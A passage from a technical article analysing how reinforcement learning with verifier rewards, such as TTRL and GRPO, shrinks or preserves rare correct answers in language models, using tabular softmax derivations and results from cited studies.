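| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 39.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 0.3 | collapsed |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost accuracy on a test where it was right more than half the time and gained on one where it was right 7 per cent of the time. All four losses were on multiple-choice tests. Wrong samples may agree on the same answer more often when there are only a few options than when the problem is open-ended. That would make wrong majorities more common, but the comparison doesn't test this explanation.

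Some of TTRL's gains probably have little to do with which answer wins the majority vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7 to 73.0 per cent on MATH-500. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version rose only from 73.2 to 77.9. The base model may have gained much of its 40 points by learning to format answers as expected. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the early gains from this family of rewards to learning the correct output format.

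Whether training collapses also depends on the number of problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The model's output also changed less with small sets. After 600 steps, its KL divergence from the starting model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32. Training directly on the 40 problems of AMC23, a mathematics competition, raised accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a later fall. TTRL was designed for this setting, in which the model trains on the test questions themselves.

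In their most extreme test, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the vote never picked the right answer, and the model's sampled answers agreed with each other more and more. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC23 still improved. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that training preserved the correct answers to the training questions.

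## Does rewarding every correct answer protect a rare one?

Rewarding every correct answer does not by itself protect a rare one. In the tabular softmax model, a question's only correct answer always gains probability on average, however rare it is. If a question has several correct answers, the most common one always gains, but a rare one can lose probability even while the model gets better at the question.

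Many mathematics questions have only one correct final answer but usually several ways of reaching it. The same calculation applies to these ways if each "answer" stands for a group of similar solutions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses the model this way, with one item for each reasoning strategy.

### The loss criterion

Let P be the total probability of all correct answers, C2 the sum of their squared probabilities, and W2 the same sum for the wrong answers. With a reward of 1 or 0, the average reward is P, so a correct answer has an expected advantage of 1 − P and a wrong one has −P. As before, the ordinary gradient multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability, so the expected logit changes are

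correct answer i: Δz_i = η p_i (1 − P)

wrong answer j: Δz_j = −η p_j P

To first order, the normalisation term is the average of these changes, η[(1 − P)C2 − P·W2]. Subtracting it from Δz_i gives

change in log p_i ≈ η [P·W2 − (1 − P)(C2 − p_i)]

So a correct answer loses probability exactly when

**(1 − P)(C2 − p_i) > P·W2**

The left side measures how much the other correct answers lower the probability of answer i, and the right side measures how much probability the wrong answers free up as they become less likely. If answer i is the only correct one, C2 is p_i², so the left side is negative and the answer's probability can't fall.

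The criterion also holds for GRPO with groups of any size. The weight GRPO gives a sample depends on whether it is correct and how many samples in its group are correct, but not on which correct answer it is. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore multiplies all the expected logit changes by the same factor, which changes the speed of training but not its direction.

Suppose one correct answer has probability 0.50 and another has 0.02, so P is 0.52 and C2 is 0.2504. The remaining 0.48 could belong to a single wrong answer, or to 48 wrong answers with 0.01 each:

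| | One wrong answer at 0.48 | 48 wrong answers at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − P)(C2 − p_i) for the rare answer | 0.1106 | 0.1106 |
| P·W2 | 0.1198 | 0.0025 |
| Change in log p, rare correct answer | +0.009η | −0.108η |
| Change in log p, common correct answer | +0.240η | +0.122η |

The rare answer gains slightly in the first case and loses in the second, although the model is right equally often in both. The difference comes from how probability is spread over the wrong answers. Training lowers a wrong answer's logit in proportion to its probability, by 0.25η for the answer at 0.48 but only 0.005η for an answer at 0.01. When the errors are scattered, training barely lowers any of their logits, and the common correct answer takes probability from all the other answers, including the rare correct one.

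When an answer is very rare, p_i hardly matters, and the answer loses if P times the chance that two correct samples agree is greater than (1 − P) times the chance that two wrong samples agree. On a hard question with a popular wrong answer, a rare correct answer can therefore gain at first, but it starts to lose as P rises toward 1. In the example above with a single wrong answer, the gain ends when P reaches about 0.54, and by then the rare answer's probability has risen by less than a thousandth of its value.

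The rare answer's *share* of the correct probability falls in both cases. Subtracting one logit change from the other gives, for any two correct answers,

**change in log(p_i / p_j) = η (1 − P)(p_i − p_j)**

This is 0.23η in both columns of the table. Whichever correct answer is ahead pulls further ahead on average.

### Is this collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is. They study the tabular softmax model with exact gradients and very small steps, and allow any rewards. If a_i is answer i's reward minus the current average reward, their Theorem 3.1 gives

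d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The theorem is correct, and with rewards of 1 and 0, two correct answers both have a = 1 − P, so it reduces to the formula above. Sinha and colleagues then describe a feedback loop in which the answer with the largest product p·a gains probability, which makes the product larger, and its odds over every other answer rise exponentially until it has all the probability. They call the collapse inevitable and "independent of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization, or optimization algorithm".

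That conclusion is much broader than the theorem. For one thing, the optimisation algorithm does matter. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, point out that natural policy gradient, which maximises the same expected reward, keeps the ratio between equally rewarded options constant. Its expected logit change is simply ηr_i, with no factor of p_i, so

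d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = η (r_i − r_j)

which is zero for two correct answers. In the example, natural gradient would take the correct answers from 0.50 and 0.02 to about 0.96 and 0.04. The rare answer's probability would nearly double. (The abstract by Sinha and colleagues describes the log-ratio as changing linearly with the difference in rewards. That fits natural gradient and not their own theorem.)

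Natural gradient keeps the ratio constant only on average. Its updates are large whenever the model samples a rare answer, so a single run can drift far from the starting ratio. Language-model training doesn't normally use a true natural gradient either, so this counterexample is more a reason to avoid the word "inevitable" than evidence of what happens in practice.

An entropy bonus also changes the result, at least in the tabular model. If training maximises expected reward plus τ times the entropy, the gradient vanishes only where p_i is proportional to exp(r_i/τ), which makes all correct answers equally likely. With the 48 wrong answers and τ = 0.1, both correct answers would end at a probability of about 0.499 each. The pressure to collapse therefore doesn't make collapse inevitable, because a bonus can balance it. Sinha and colleagues would reply that the bonus merely opposes that pressure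 and needs careful tuning, which is a fair point about how difficult it is to use.

One of their experiments shows that an entropy bonus can fail. They trained a model to move through a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The model found both early in training, but after training with GRPO and an entropy bonus, it went to the first nearly 100 per cent of the time. If it had taken every path equally often, it would have reached the first destination five times as often as the second, so the number of paths alone doesn't explain the result.

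### How fast the leader pulls away

The exponential growth also doesn't hold for verifier rewards, because the advantage, 1 − P, shrinks toward zero as the model learns the question. In the example, the log-ratio grows by 0.23η per update at the start, by about 0.09η when P is 0.90, and by about 0.01η when P is 0.99. If every answer is correct, the expected change is zero, so any split of probability among the correct answers can persist, apart from sampling noise.

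How quickly does 1 − P shrink? Adding up the expected changes in all the wrong answers gives

d(1 − P)/dt = −η [P²·W2 + (1 − P)²·C2]

W2 is at most (1 − P)², so the right-hand side is of order (1 − P)², and 1 − P shrinks like 1/t. The log-ratio of two correct answers then grows at a rate proportional to 1/t, so its total growth is proportional to log t, and the ratio itself grows like a power of t. With k wrong answers, that power is k/(k + 1) in the long run. At that power, reaching a ratio of 1,000 takes about 100 times as many updates as reaching 100 if there is one wrong answer, and about 10 times as many if there are 48. If the ratio grew exponentially, each tenfold rise would take the same number of updates.

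GRPO speeds this up, but the log-ratio still grows like log t. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes 1 − P shrink like 1/t², a rate that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive in *Rate or Fate?*. The log-ratio then grows at a rate proportional to √(1 − P), which is again of order 1/t.

So the leader pulls away slowly, but does it ever stop? Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio of two top-rewarded options always keeps growing if they start unequal, but they leave its limit open. Their proof uses the quantity e^(−z_i). Under the expected ordinary gradient it falls at the same rate for every correct answer:

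d/dt e^(−z_i) = −η (1 − P) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The *difference* between two correct answers' values of e^(−z) therefore stays constant. With rewards of 1 and 0, 1 − P shrinks no faster than 1/t, so its sum over time is infinite. The leading correct answer's logit therefore grows without limit, and its e^(−z) goes to zero. Every other correct answer's e^(−z) stays above its constant, positive difference from the leader's. The ratio of the leader's probability to any other correct answer's therefore goes to infinity, and the leader's probability approaches 1. Sinha and colleagues are right on this point for the ordinary gradient.

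A real run stops long before that. The sum of all the logits also stays constant, and together with the constant difference this fixes the rare answer's probability at each level of P. Starting from 0.02, with steps small enough for the expected drift to dominate, it goes as follows:

| Total correct probability P | Rare answer, one wrong answer | Rare answer, 48 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
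| 0.90 | 0.013 | 0.0045 |
| 0.99 | 0.0043 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 0.0014 | 0.00005 |

With a single wrong answer, the rare answer gains probability at first, but it has lost more than three quarters of its probability by the time the model is right 99 per cent of the time. With scattered errors, it has lost almost 98 per cent by that point. GRPO follows the same path at a different speed. Most of the loss happens while accuracy is still rising, which is when people want to keep training, so the slow log t rate offers little reassurance.

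An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues comes close to testing this on a language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to imitate a mixture of three characters, which answer questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refuse later ones. The characters made up 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the training data. The team then used GRPO to train the model on questions labelled 2025, which the second and third characters both answer. The model improved on 2025 questions but still did poorly on 2026 ones, so the third character had not become dominant. The tabular calculation predicts that the ratio of the second character to the third would grow from 3:1 to about 39:1 by the time P reached 0.99. However, the tests always used the model's most likely token, so the results would have been much the same if the ratio had stayed at 3:1.

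### The same loop with sampled batches

Lochab and colleagues describe the loop in terms of batches, in four steps:

1. The model samples common correct answers more often. In a batch of K, an answer with probability p appears Kp times on average.
2. All correct samples have the same positive weight, A⁺, so an answer's total push is proportional to how often it appears.
3. The log-ratio of two correct answers therefore grows on average, by ηA⁺K(p_1 − p_2).
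4. Once an answer's probability is far below 1/K, most batches miss it, and it gets almost no direct push.

The third step repeats Theorem 3.1 with sums over the batch instead of averages. Lochab and colleagues conclude that the ratio diverges at an accelerating rate. This would follow if A⁺ were constant, but in GRPO A⁺ shrinks towards zero as the model improves. In the example above, the log-ratio grows fastest at about P = 0.5 and more slowly after that. They also assume in the proof that an unsampled correct answer always loses probability, but negative weights on wrong samples can raise that answer's probability.

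Their controlled experiment supports the general picture. They trained a softmax model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, for 300 steps of GRPO. They tried three starting ratios for the correct outputs and ran each with five random seeds:

| Starting ratio | Which correct output won | Final entropy among correct outputs, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial leader in all five runs | 16% |
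| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial leader in all five runs | 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | The first output in three runs, the others in one each | Not given |

An entropy of 16 per cent means that the most likely correct output has about 96 per cent of the total probability of correct outputs, and 32 per cent means that it has roughly 90 per cent. So after 300 steps, one correct output dominated but the others remained possible.

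The equal start is the most informative case because the expected drift in the ratios is zero there, so chance has to put one output ahead before drift can widen the lead. Chance also moves the ratios in plain self-training, but the leader then tends to pull further ahead only with verifier rewards. This fits the results, in which one output came to dominate in every run but not always the same one. Five runs per setting are few, but the tabular model is simple enough that the conclusion rests mostly on the calculation.

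### Where the probability of a penalised answer goes

GRPO gives wrong samples negative weights, and it would be natural to expect the probability they lose to go partly to rare correct answers. Very little of it does, because of the squeezing effect: a penalty mainly raises the answers that are already likely. If the batch is one sample of a wrong answer y, with weight −1, the first-order formula for a missing answer j changes sign:

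change in log p_j ≈ η (p_j + p_y − S2)

where S2 is the collision probability. A rare answer gains only if the penalised answer is common enough for p_y to exceed about S2. If the penalised answer is less common than that, the rare answer *loses*. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* attributes the effect to improperly applied gradient ascent, that is, to steps that push a sample's likelihood down.

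Both cases from the loss criterion show the effect:

| Change in probability after penalising one wrong sample | One wrong answer at 0.48 | 48 wrong answers at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised answer | −0.2500η | −0.0124η |
| Common correct answer (0.50) | +0.2496η | +0.1274η |
| Rare correct answer (0.02) | +0.0004η | −0.0045η |
| The other 47 wrong answers together | – | −0.1105η |

In the first case, the rare answer makes up about 4 per cent of the remaining probability but receives less than 0.2 per cent of the probability that the wrong answer loses. In the second, the common answer gains ten times as much probability as the penalised answer loses. The rest of that gain comes from all the other answers, including the rare correct one.

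RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, describe the same effect for a single token and consider it useful. In their setting, a model divides nearly all its probability among N likely tokens, each of which might begin a different approach to the problem. Their Proposition 4.2 states that penalizing one of these tokens moves its probability mainly to the other N − 1. So if the model has learned several approaches well, penalizing one that fails makes the others more likely.

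The formula above confirms this for N equally likely tokens, and also shows how little rarer tokens gain. With four tokens at 0.2475 each and the remaining 0.01 spread over a tail, penalising one of the four raises the log-probability of each of the other three by 0.25η. A tail token with probability 0.001 gains 0.0035η, about 70 times less. Penalising a failed approach therefore mainly helps other approaches that are already common.

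Removing the penalties on wrong samples doesn't help rare answers in expectation. If every sample has a weight of 1, the expected change in the logits is zero, so the average push from the correct samples exactly cancels the average push from the wrong ones. Raising the correct samples by one unit is therefore the same update, on average, as lowering the wrong samples by one unit. The same loss criterion applies to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which has no penalties, as long as it takes one small step per fresh batch. Penalties do change the update from an individual batch, and the difference can matter when steps are large.

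### When the verifier makes mistakes

Real verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. A set of unit tests may miss a bug, for instance, or an answer checker may not recognise an unusual form of the right answer. Rad and colleagues describe such a verifier by a single number:

J = (share of correct samples it accepts) − (share of wrong samples it accepts)

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts at random has J = 0. The average reward is now J·P plus a constant, so the expected advantage is J(1 − P) for a correct answer and −J·P for a wrong one. Every expected logit change is multiplied by J:

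change in log p_i ≈ ηJ [P·W2 − (1 − P)(C2 − p_i)]

If J is positive, **these errors don't change which answers gain and which lose**. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct samples and 30 per cent of wrong ones has J = 0.6, so the rare answer follows the same path as it would without errors, but at 60 per cent of the speed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the speed. According to Rad and colleagues, 1 − P shrinks near the end of training like 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer and like 1/t if it sometimes does.

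They conclude that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. In their analysis, the correct answer with the highest starting probability comes to dominate whenever J is positive, so a noisy verifier doesn't protect rare correct answers either. It only slows their decline, along with the gains in accuracy.

A negative J reverses these effects. Suppose the verifier accepts 40 per cent of correct samples and 60 per cent of wrong ones, so J = −0.2. With the 48 scattered wrong answers, the rare correct answer at first gains 0.022η in log-probability, and the correct answers become more equal in probability, but their total probability falls toward zero.

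Rad and colleagues tested the boundary by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Python programming tasks and adding artificial errors to the rewards. As predicted, validation accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it supports the prediction about P but does not test the one about which correct solutions survive.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier is equally likely to reject any correct answer. That is doubtful for rare ones, since a narrow set of tests might reject an unusual but valid program. Suppose the verifier always accepts the common correct answer but accepts the rare one only 90 per cent of the time. The rare answer then has a lower expected reward, and Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient drives the probability of every option with less than the highest expected reward to zero. Natural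 gradient no longer protects the rare answer either, because the log-ratio grows by 0.1η per update for as long as training continues, instead of staying constant. After 50/η updates, the ratio of the common answer's probability to the rare one's is about 150 times what it was at the start.

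## Can a suppressed answer come back?

In the tabular softmax model, a suppressed answer can usually come back, because its probability never reaches zero in a finite number of steps. If it is the question's only correct answer, a verifier reward restores it after a number of updates roughly proportional to one over its probability. A competing mediocre answer that earns partial credit can make recovery take millions of times longer. If another correct answer already has most of the probability, the reward gives the rare one no advantage that would bring it back.

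### Why rare answers get so little help

An answer with probability p appears in a batch of N samples with probability at most Np. If top-k or top-p sampling excludes the answer, the chance is zero no matter how large the batch is.

The average gradient shrinks as well. In the tabular model, d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that if no advantage exceeds B in absolute value, then

**expected absolute gradient on logit i ≤ 2B·p_i(1 − p_i)**

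Each sample contributes its advantage times (1 − p_i) if it gives answer i, and times −p_i if it doesn't. These cases have probabilities p_i and 1 − p_i, so each case adds at most B·p_i(1 − p_i) to the average.

A rare answer is seldom sampled, but when it is, the update is just as large. One correct sample in a GRPO batch of 64 raises its answer's logit by 0.12η, whether the answer's probability was 0.01 or 0.00001.

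Exact gradients include every answer in every update, but they don't solve the problem, because the ordinary gradient still multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward functions that differ only on a set of rare answers. For any fixed training time, the two rewards produce nearly the same model if the set's starting probability is low enough. So for a while, it hardly matters whether a very rare answer counts as right or wrong. The paper's condition is very conservative. To guarantee that the two models stay within 0.01 of each other for ten steps of size 0.1, it requires a starting probability below about one in a million.

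### Certain in the end, but slow

Suppose a question has one correct answer, which the model gives with a small probability p, and a verifier scores that answer 1 and all others 0. The formula behind the loss criterion then implies that each update raises log p by between ηp and 2ηp, depending on how widely the wrong answers are spread. The correct answer therefore needs about 1/(2ηp) to 1/(ηp) updates to become common. With p starting at 0.001 and η = 0.1, that is 5,000 to 10,000 updates, and an answer ten times rarer needs ten times as many. GRPO with groups of 64 is about eight times faster while the answer is rare, because it gives a lone correct sample in a group a weight of 7.9.

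General theorems also guarantee that training converges to the best answer, but their bounds allow it to take much longer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, the average reward after t steps is within 5/(t·c²) of the maximum, where c is the lowest probability the best answer has had so far. If c is 0.001, the bound is of no use before about five million steps.

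*Small steps no more* proves that noisy updates from single samples converge to the best answer with probability 1 at any constant step size. The proof assumes that no two answers have the same average reward. A verifier breaks this assumption whenever a question has two or more wrong answers, but the result probably still holds.

The simulations in that work show that such a guarantee can be of little use in a real run. They used four answers, with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ten runs of a million steps at each step size η. With η = 1 or 10, every run quickly settled on the best answer. With η = 100, one run was still far from it at the end, and with η = 1,000, three runs were.

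A short calculation suggests why. All four answers start out equally likely. With η = 1,000, a single reward of 0.05 for the second-best answer raises its log-odds over each of the others by 50, so each of the others now has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². The next million samples will almost certainly all be the second-best answer.

### How a mediocre answer traps the model

Even with small steps, the best answer can take a long time to recover if another answer earns an intermediate reward. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three answers whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. These could be the acceptance rates of a faulty verifier that always accepts one correct solution, usually accepts another and occasionally accepts a wrong one. The starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so the average reward is 0.149. The first update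 raises the best answer's logit by 0.0085η and the second-best's by 0.0376η, because the second-best is five times as common.

The second-best answer soon dominates. After that, the best answer gains on it only while the best is at least four times as likely as the worst. The worst answer, though now rare, keeps the average reward slightly below the second-best's 0.9, which gives the second-best a small positive advantage. The update weights each answer's advantage by its probability, so this small advantage counts almost in full, while the rare best answer's larger advantage of about 0.1 counts very little. With exact gradients, the model needed more than 7,000 steps to escape this state.

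In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang and colleagues show that if the best of K answers starts at a small probability x, training on fresh samples takes at least on the order of x^−(K−1) steps to get close to the maximum reward. They assume expected gradients, at least three answers, positive average rewards, and no ties for best or second-best answer.

The exponent arises because these updates never change the sum of the logits. While the best answer's logit barely moves, the K − 2 worst answers fall until they are about as rare as the best one. Each of their logits drops by about log(1/x), so the second-best answer's logit must rise by about (K − 2) log(1/x). The odds of the second-best answer over the best therefore grow from about 1/x to about x^−(K−1). With four answers, a best answer that starts at a probability of 0.001 falls to around 10⁻⁹ before it recovers.

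The trap depends on the intermediate reward. Shang and colleagues prove that if the mediocre answer gets the lowest possible reward instead, the best answer takes over within a time of order 1/x. With the intermediate reward, their lower bound on this time is of order x^(−14/13). If the constants are equal, that is only about three times as long at x = 10⁻⁶. Wang and colleagues' bound shows that the delay can be far longer.

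Shang and colleagues also found this kind of trap in a language model. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on requests with two extra instructions each, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

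### Why stale samples can help

A model can escape the trap much sooner if it trains for S steps on samples from an older version of itself before drawing new ones. Let q be the older model's probabilities, μ_i the average reward of answer i, and J the average reward under q. If each sample's weight is its raw reward, the expected update is

Δz_i = η (q_i μ_i − J p_i)

With fresh samples, q equals p and the update is the ordinary gradient. With stale samples, q stays fixed while p changes, and the update keeps pushing p_i until it reaches q_i μ_i / J. Common answers reach their targets early and stop moving, while a rare answer keeps moving toward its target. Once all answers reach their targets, the odds of the best answer over any other have been multiplied by the ratio of their rewards, however rare the best answer was.

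Reaching the target takes on the order of 1/x steps for an answer with probability x. Each round then adds at least a fixed amount to the best answer's log-odds, so about log(1/x) rounds are enough. Wang and colleagues prove that with S of order 1/x, the total is at most of order (1/x)·log(1/x) steps. With all constants set to 1, the difference is enormous:

| Starting probability x | Fresh samples, 3 answers | Fresh samples, 4 answers | Stale samples |
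|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million | 460 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 1 billion | 6,900 |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 1 trillion | 92,000 |

In the example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the best answer's probability would pass one half after 16 rounds of complete fitting, though each round would take many steps. Wang and colleagues ran simulations with 10 and 100 answers, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Training on fresh samples stalled for a long time at an average reward of about 0.7, while training with S = 512 kept improving towards the maximum.

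Stale samples only change how long the model takes to get near the best answer. For any fixed S and a small enough η, the model still converges to that answer, and the remaining gap in reward eventually shrinks like 1/T, where T is the number of steps.

The target also matters when a question has several correct answers. With rewards of 1 and 0, it is the old distribution restricted to correct answers. A complete fit therefore preserves their ratios, whereas fresh samples push the leader further ahead. (The convergence theorems don't cover this case, since they need a single best answer and positive rewards.)

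All of this assumes an unlimited number of samples. In the general version of the algorithm, each step draws N new samples from the older model. A round of 1/x steps therefore uses N/x samples, and the rare answer appears N times on average. With N = 8, the chance that it never appears in a round is about 0.03 per cent. If a single batch of 64 is reused for thousands of steps instead, an answer missing from that batch never appears during those steps.

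### When a model commits for good

A suppressed answer can also be lost permanently. With exact gradients, natural policy gradient converges to the best answer exponentially fast, but with sampled gradients it can converge to a wrong answer and stay there.

Suppose there are two answers, every sample has a weight of 1, and the model keeps sampling the same answer. Under the ordinary gradient, each sample raises that answer's log-odds by 2η(1 − p), where p is its probability. The steps shrink as p approaches 1, and after t samples the other answer's probability is about 1/(2ηt). These probabilities sum to infinity, so the streak is certain to end. Under natural policy gradient, each sample raises the log-odds by η/p, which is never less than η. The other answer's probability then shrinks exponentially, so the sum is finite and the streak can last forever.

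In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turn this argument into a general test. If repeated samples of a wrong answer make the model approach certainty faster than 1/t, the method isn't sure to find the best answer. They prove that natural policy gradient can commit to any answer when rewards are positive, there is no baseline and samples come from the current model. They also prove that, within a broad class of methods, any method certain to find the best answer cannot converge faster than 1/t.

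*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) studies natural policy gradient with one right answer (reward 1), one wrong answer (reward 0) and a baseline of −1, which gives a wrong sample a weight of +1. If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.1, multiplying the chances of missing it at every step gives a 34 per cent chance that the model never samples it when the step size is 0.1, and a 77 per cent chance when it is 0.5. In the paper's own simulations, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs ended on the wrong answer at three increasing step sizes, with 100 runs at each.

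Whether this can happen depends on the baseline. A baseline between 0 and 1 makes wrong samples lower the probability of the wrong answer, so every update makes the correct answer more likely. Choosing a baseline is harder with three answers and rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Chung and colleagues prove that even the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates can let the model commit to the second-best answer.

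According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), sampled natural policy gradient converges to the best answer at a rate of 1/t if the baseline equals the current average reward, even though the variance of the updates remains unbounded. Convergence depends on how strongly each sample can push the model rather than on how noisy the updates are.

Natural policy gradient preserves the ratio of two correct answers on average, but without a baseline, a single run can permanently lose one of them.

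### When another correct answer has taken over

When two answers are equally correct, the ordinary gradient on average makes the less probable one even less probable, so it can return only by luck. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated how often it returns. Their tabular model had 300 responses, each with its own logit. Two groups of responses, or modes, were correct and started with high probability, so the model was right at least 93 per cent of the time from the start. They trained it with a GRPO-style objective and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

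The experiment began with two modes of 20 responses each. They would have stayed equally likely with exact gradients, but their probabilities diverged with sampled batches, generally more so when the batches were smaller.

Li and colleagues then ran 900 trials in which the second mode had 20, 10 or 5 responses. They called a mode under-sampled once it was expected to appear less than once per batch. In 832 trials, one of the modes became under-sampled within 1,000 updates. The mode recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6 per cent of those trials, or about 22, and the typical mode fell almost to zero.

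A mode that has just crossed the threshold still appears in about 64 to 66 per cent of batches, so most of these modes kept declining even though the model still sampled them often at first. However, 200 updates are too few to distinguish a slow recovery from no recovery.

The trials included a KL penalty, which ought to bring a lost mode back eventually, since the best solution to the penalised objective keeps correct responses in their original ratio. But the penalty's pull fades in the same way as the reward's. If r_i is the reference probability of answer i, the penalty changes its logit by

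ηβ p_i [log(r_i / p_i) + KL]

where KL is the current divergence from the reference model. This also contains the factor p_i. Take two answers that started out equal, one of which has fallen to 0.001. With β = 0.05, the larger of the two values that Li and colleagues tried, the penalty alone would need well over 1,000 updates to restore it, even with η = 1. A remedy such as replay, which trains on stored copies of correct answers, avoids this problem because its push does not depend on the model sampling the answer again.

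### Unfiltered training with two answers

Plain self-training has no reward to favour either answer, yet with only two answers it never loses one permanently. Let L be the log-odds of answer 1 over answer 2, and p the probability of answer 1. With one sample per update:

- with probability p, the model samples answer 1 and L rises by 2η(1 − p);
- with probability 1 − p, it samples answer 2 and L falls by 2ηp.

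The average change in L is zero, so L is a martingale, and no step is larger than 2η. By a standard theorem, a martingale with bounded steps either settles at a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. If L settled, p would settle strictly between 0 and 1, so the model would keep sampling answer 1, and each such sample would raise L by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero. This is a contradiction, so **the log-odds swing without limit in both directions**, and each answer's probability comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often. The same argument works for larger batches.

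A return can still take an extremely long time, because the random walk slows down near certainty. With p = 0.001, η = 0.1 and N = 64, L needs about 1.6 million updates to move a typical distance of 1, and it must move 6.9 for the answer to reach a probability of one half. The answer is also more likely to become rarer first. For small steps, the average change in L is zero, so an answer at 0.001 has a 25 per cent chance of reaching one half before it falls to 0.0001, where the walk is ten times slower.

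With more than two answers, a lemma in *Small steps no more* still guarantees that the model samples at least two of them infinitely often, but it doesn't guarantee that every answer returns.

Fully refitting the model to each batch makes the loss of an answer permanent, as in Wright–Fisher drift. In this case the probability itself is a martingale, and because it is bounded between 0 and 1, it must converge rather than keep swinging back and forth.

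## What changes in a neural network, where answers share parameters?

In a neural network, an answer missing from the batch can gain probability if it resembles the answers in the batch, or lose probability faster than the tabular softmax model predicts. Training on one question can also change the model's answers to another. Both effects depend on how closely the gradients of different responses align. Measuring this alignment in a language model takes a lot of compute, so researchers more often measure the changes in probability or entropy. These measurements support some of the simple formulas much better than others.

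### From separate logits to a kernel

Let g be the batch gradient, the average of w_k ∇log p(y_k) over the N samples, where ∇ now means the derivative with respect to all the network's parameters. A plain gradient step adds ηg to the parameters, so to first order

**change in log p(y) ≈ η ∇log p(y) · g = (η/N) Σ_k w_k I(y, y_k)**

The influence I(y, y_k) is the inner product of the gradients of the log-probabilities of y and y_k. It is positive if a step that makes y_k more likely also makes y more likely. In the tabular model, the influence between two different answers i and j is S2 − p_i − p_j, which recovers the formula for a missing answer. In a network, the influence also depends on what the two responses have in common.

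Even when answers share parameters, a small training step can't make every response to a question more likely, because its influences on the responses, weighted by their current probabilities, average to zero (the score-function identity). Responses that resemble the sampled ones gain probability at the expense of the rest.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this effect step by step. Suppose training raises the likelihood of token y after a context x, and we want the change in the next-token probabilities after another context x'. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their formula, it is

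change in log p(· | x') = −η A(x') K(x', x) G(x, y) + O(η²)

- **G, the error term**, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at x. For a log-likelihood loss it is p − e(y), so it is large when the model gave y a low probability.
- **K, the similarity kernel**, is a matrix of inner products between the parameter gradients of the logits at x' and those at x. Each entry gives the effect of a push on one logit at x on one logit at x'.
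- **A, the softmax term**, subtracts the probability-weighted average of the logit changes, which keeps the total probability at one.

If x' and x are the same context and K is the identity matrix, this is the tabular softmax model.

Some of the similarity between contexts comes from the network's last layer, which multiplies a vector h, the network's internal summary of the context, by a weight matrix to produce the logits. Melo and colleagues derive the gradient for this layer, and it follows that the layer's contribution to K is the identity matrix times the inner product h'·h, where h' is the vector for another context. For this layer alone, the tabular formulas therefore still hold, with η multiplied by h'·h. Suppose training rewards 23 as a prime between 20 and 30. If the model represents "name a prime between 24 and 30" by a similar vector, the update also raises the logit of 23 there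 and lowers the logit of 29, the only correct answer. Earlier layers also contribute to K, and their contributions can link the logits of different tokens.

For an example with numbers, take the three answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and a batch containing only answer 1. Let K have ones on its diagonal and a single entry linking answers 1 and 3, with zeros elsewhere. The first-order changes in log p, in units of η, are:

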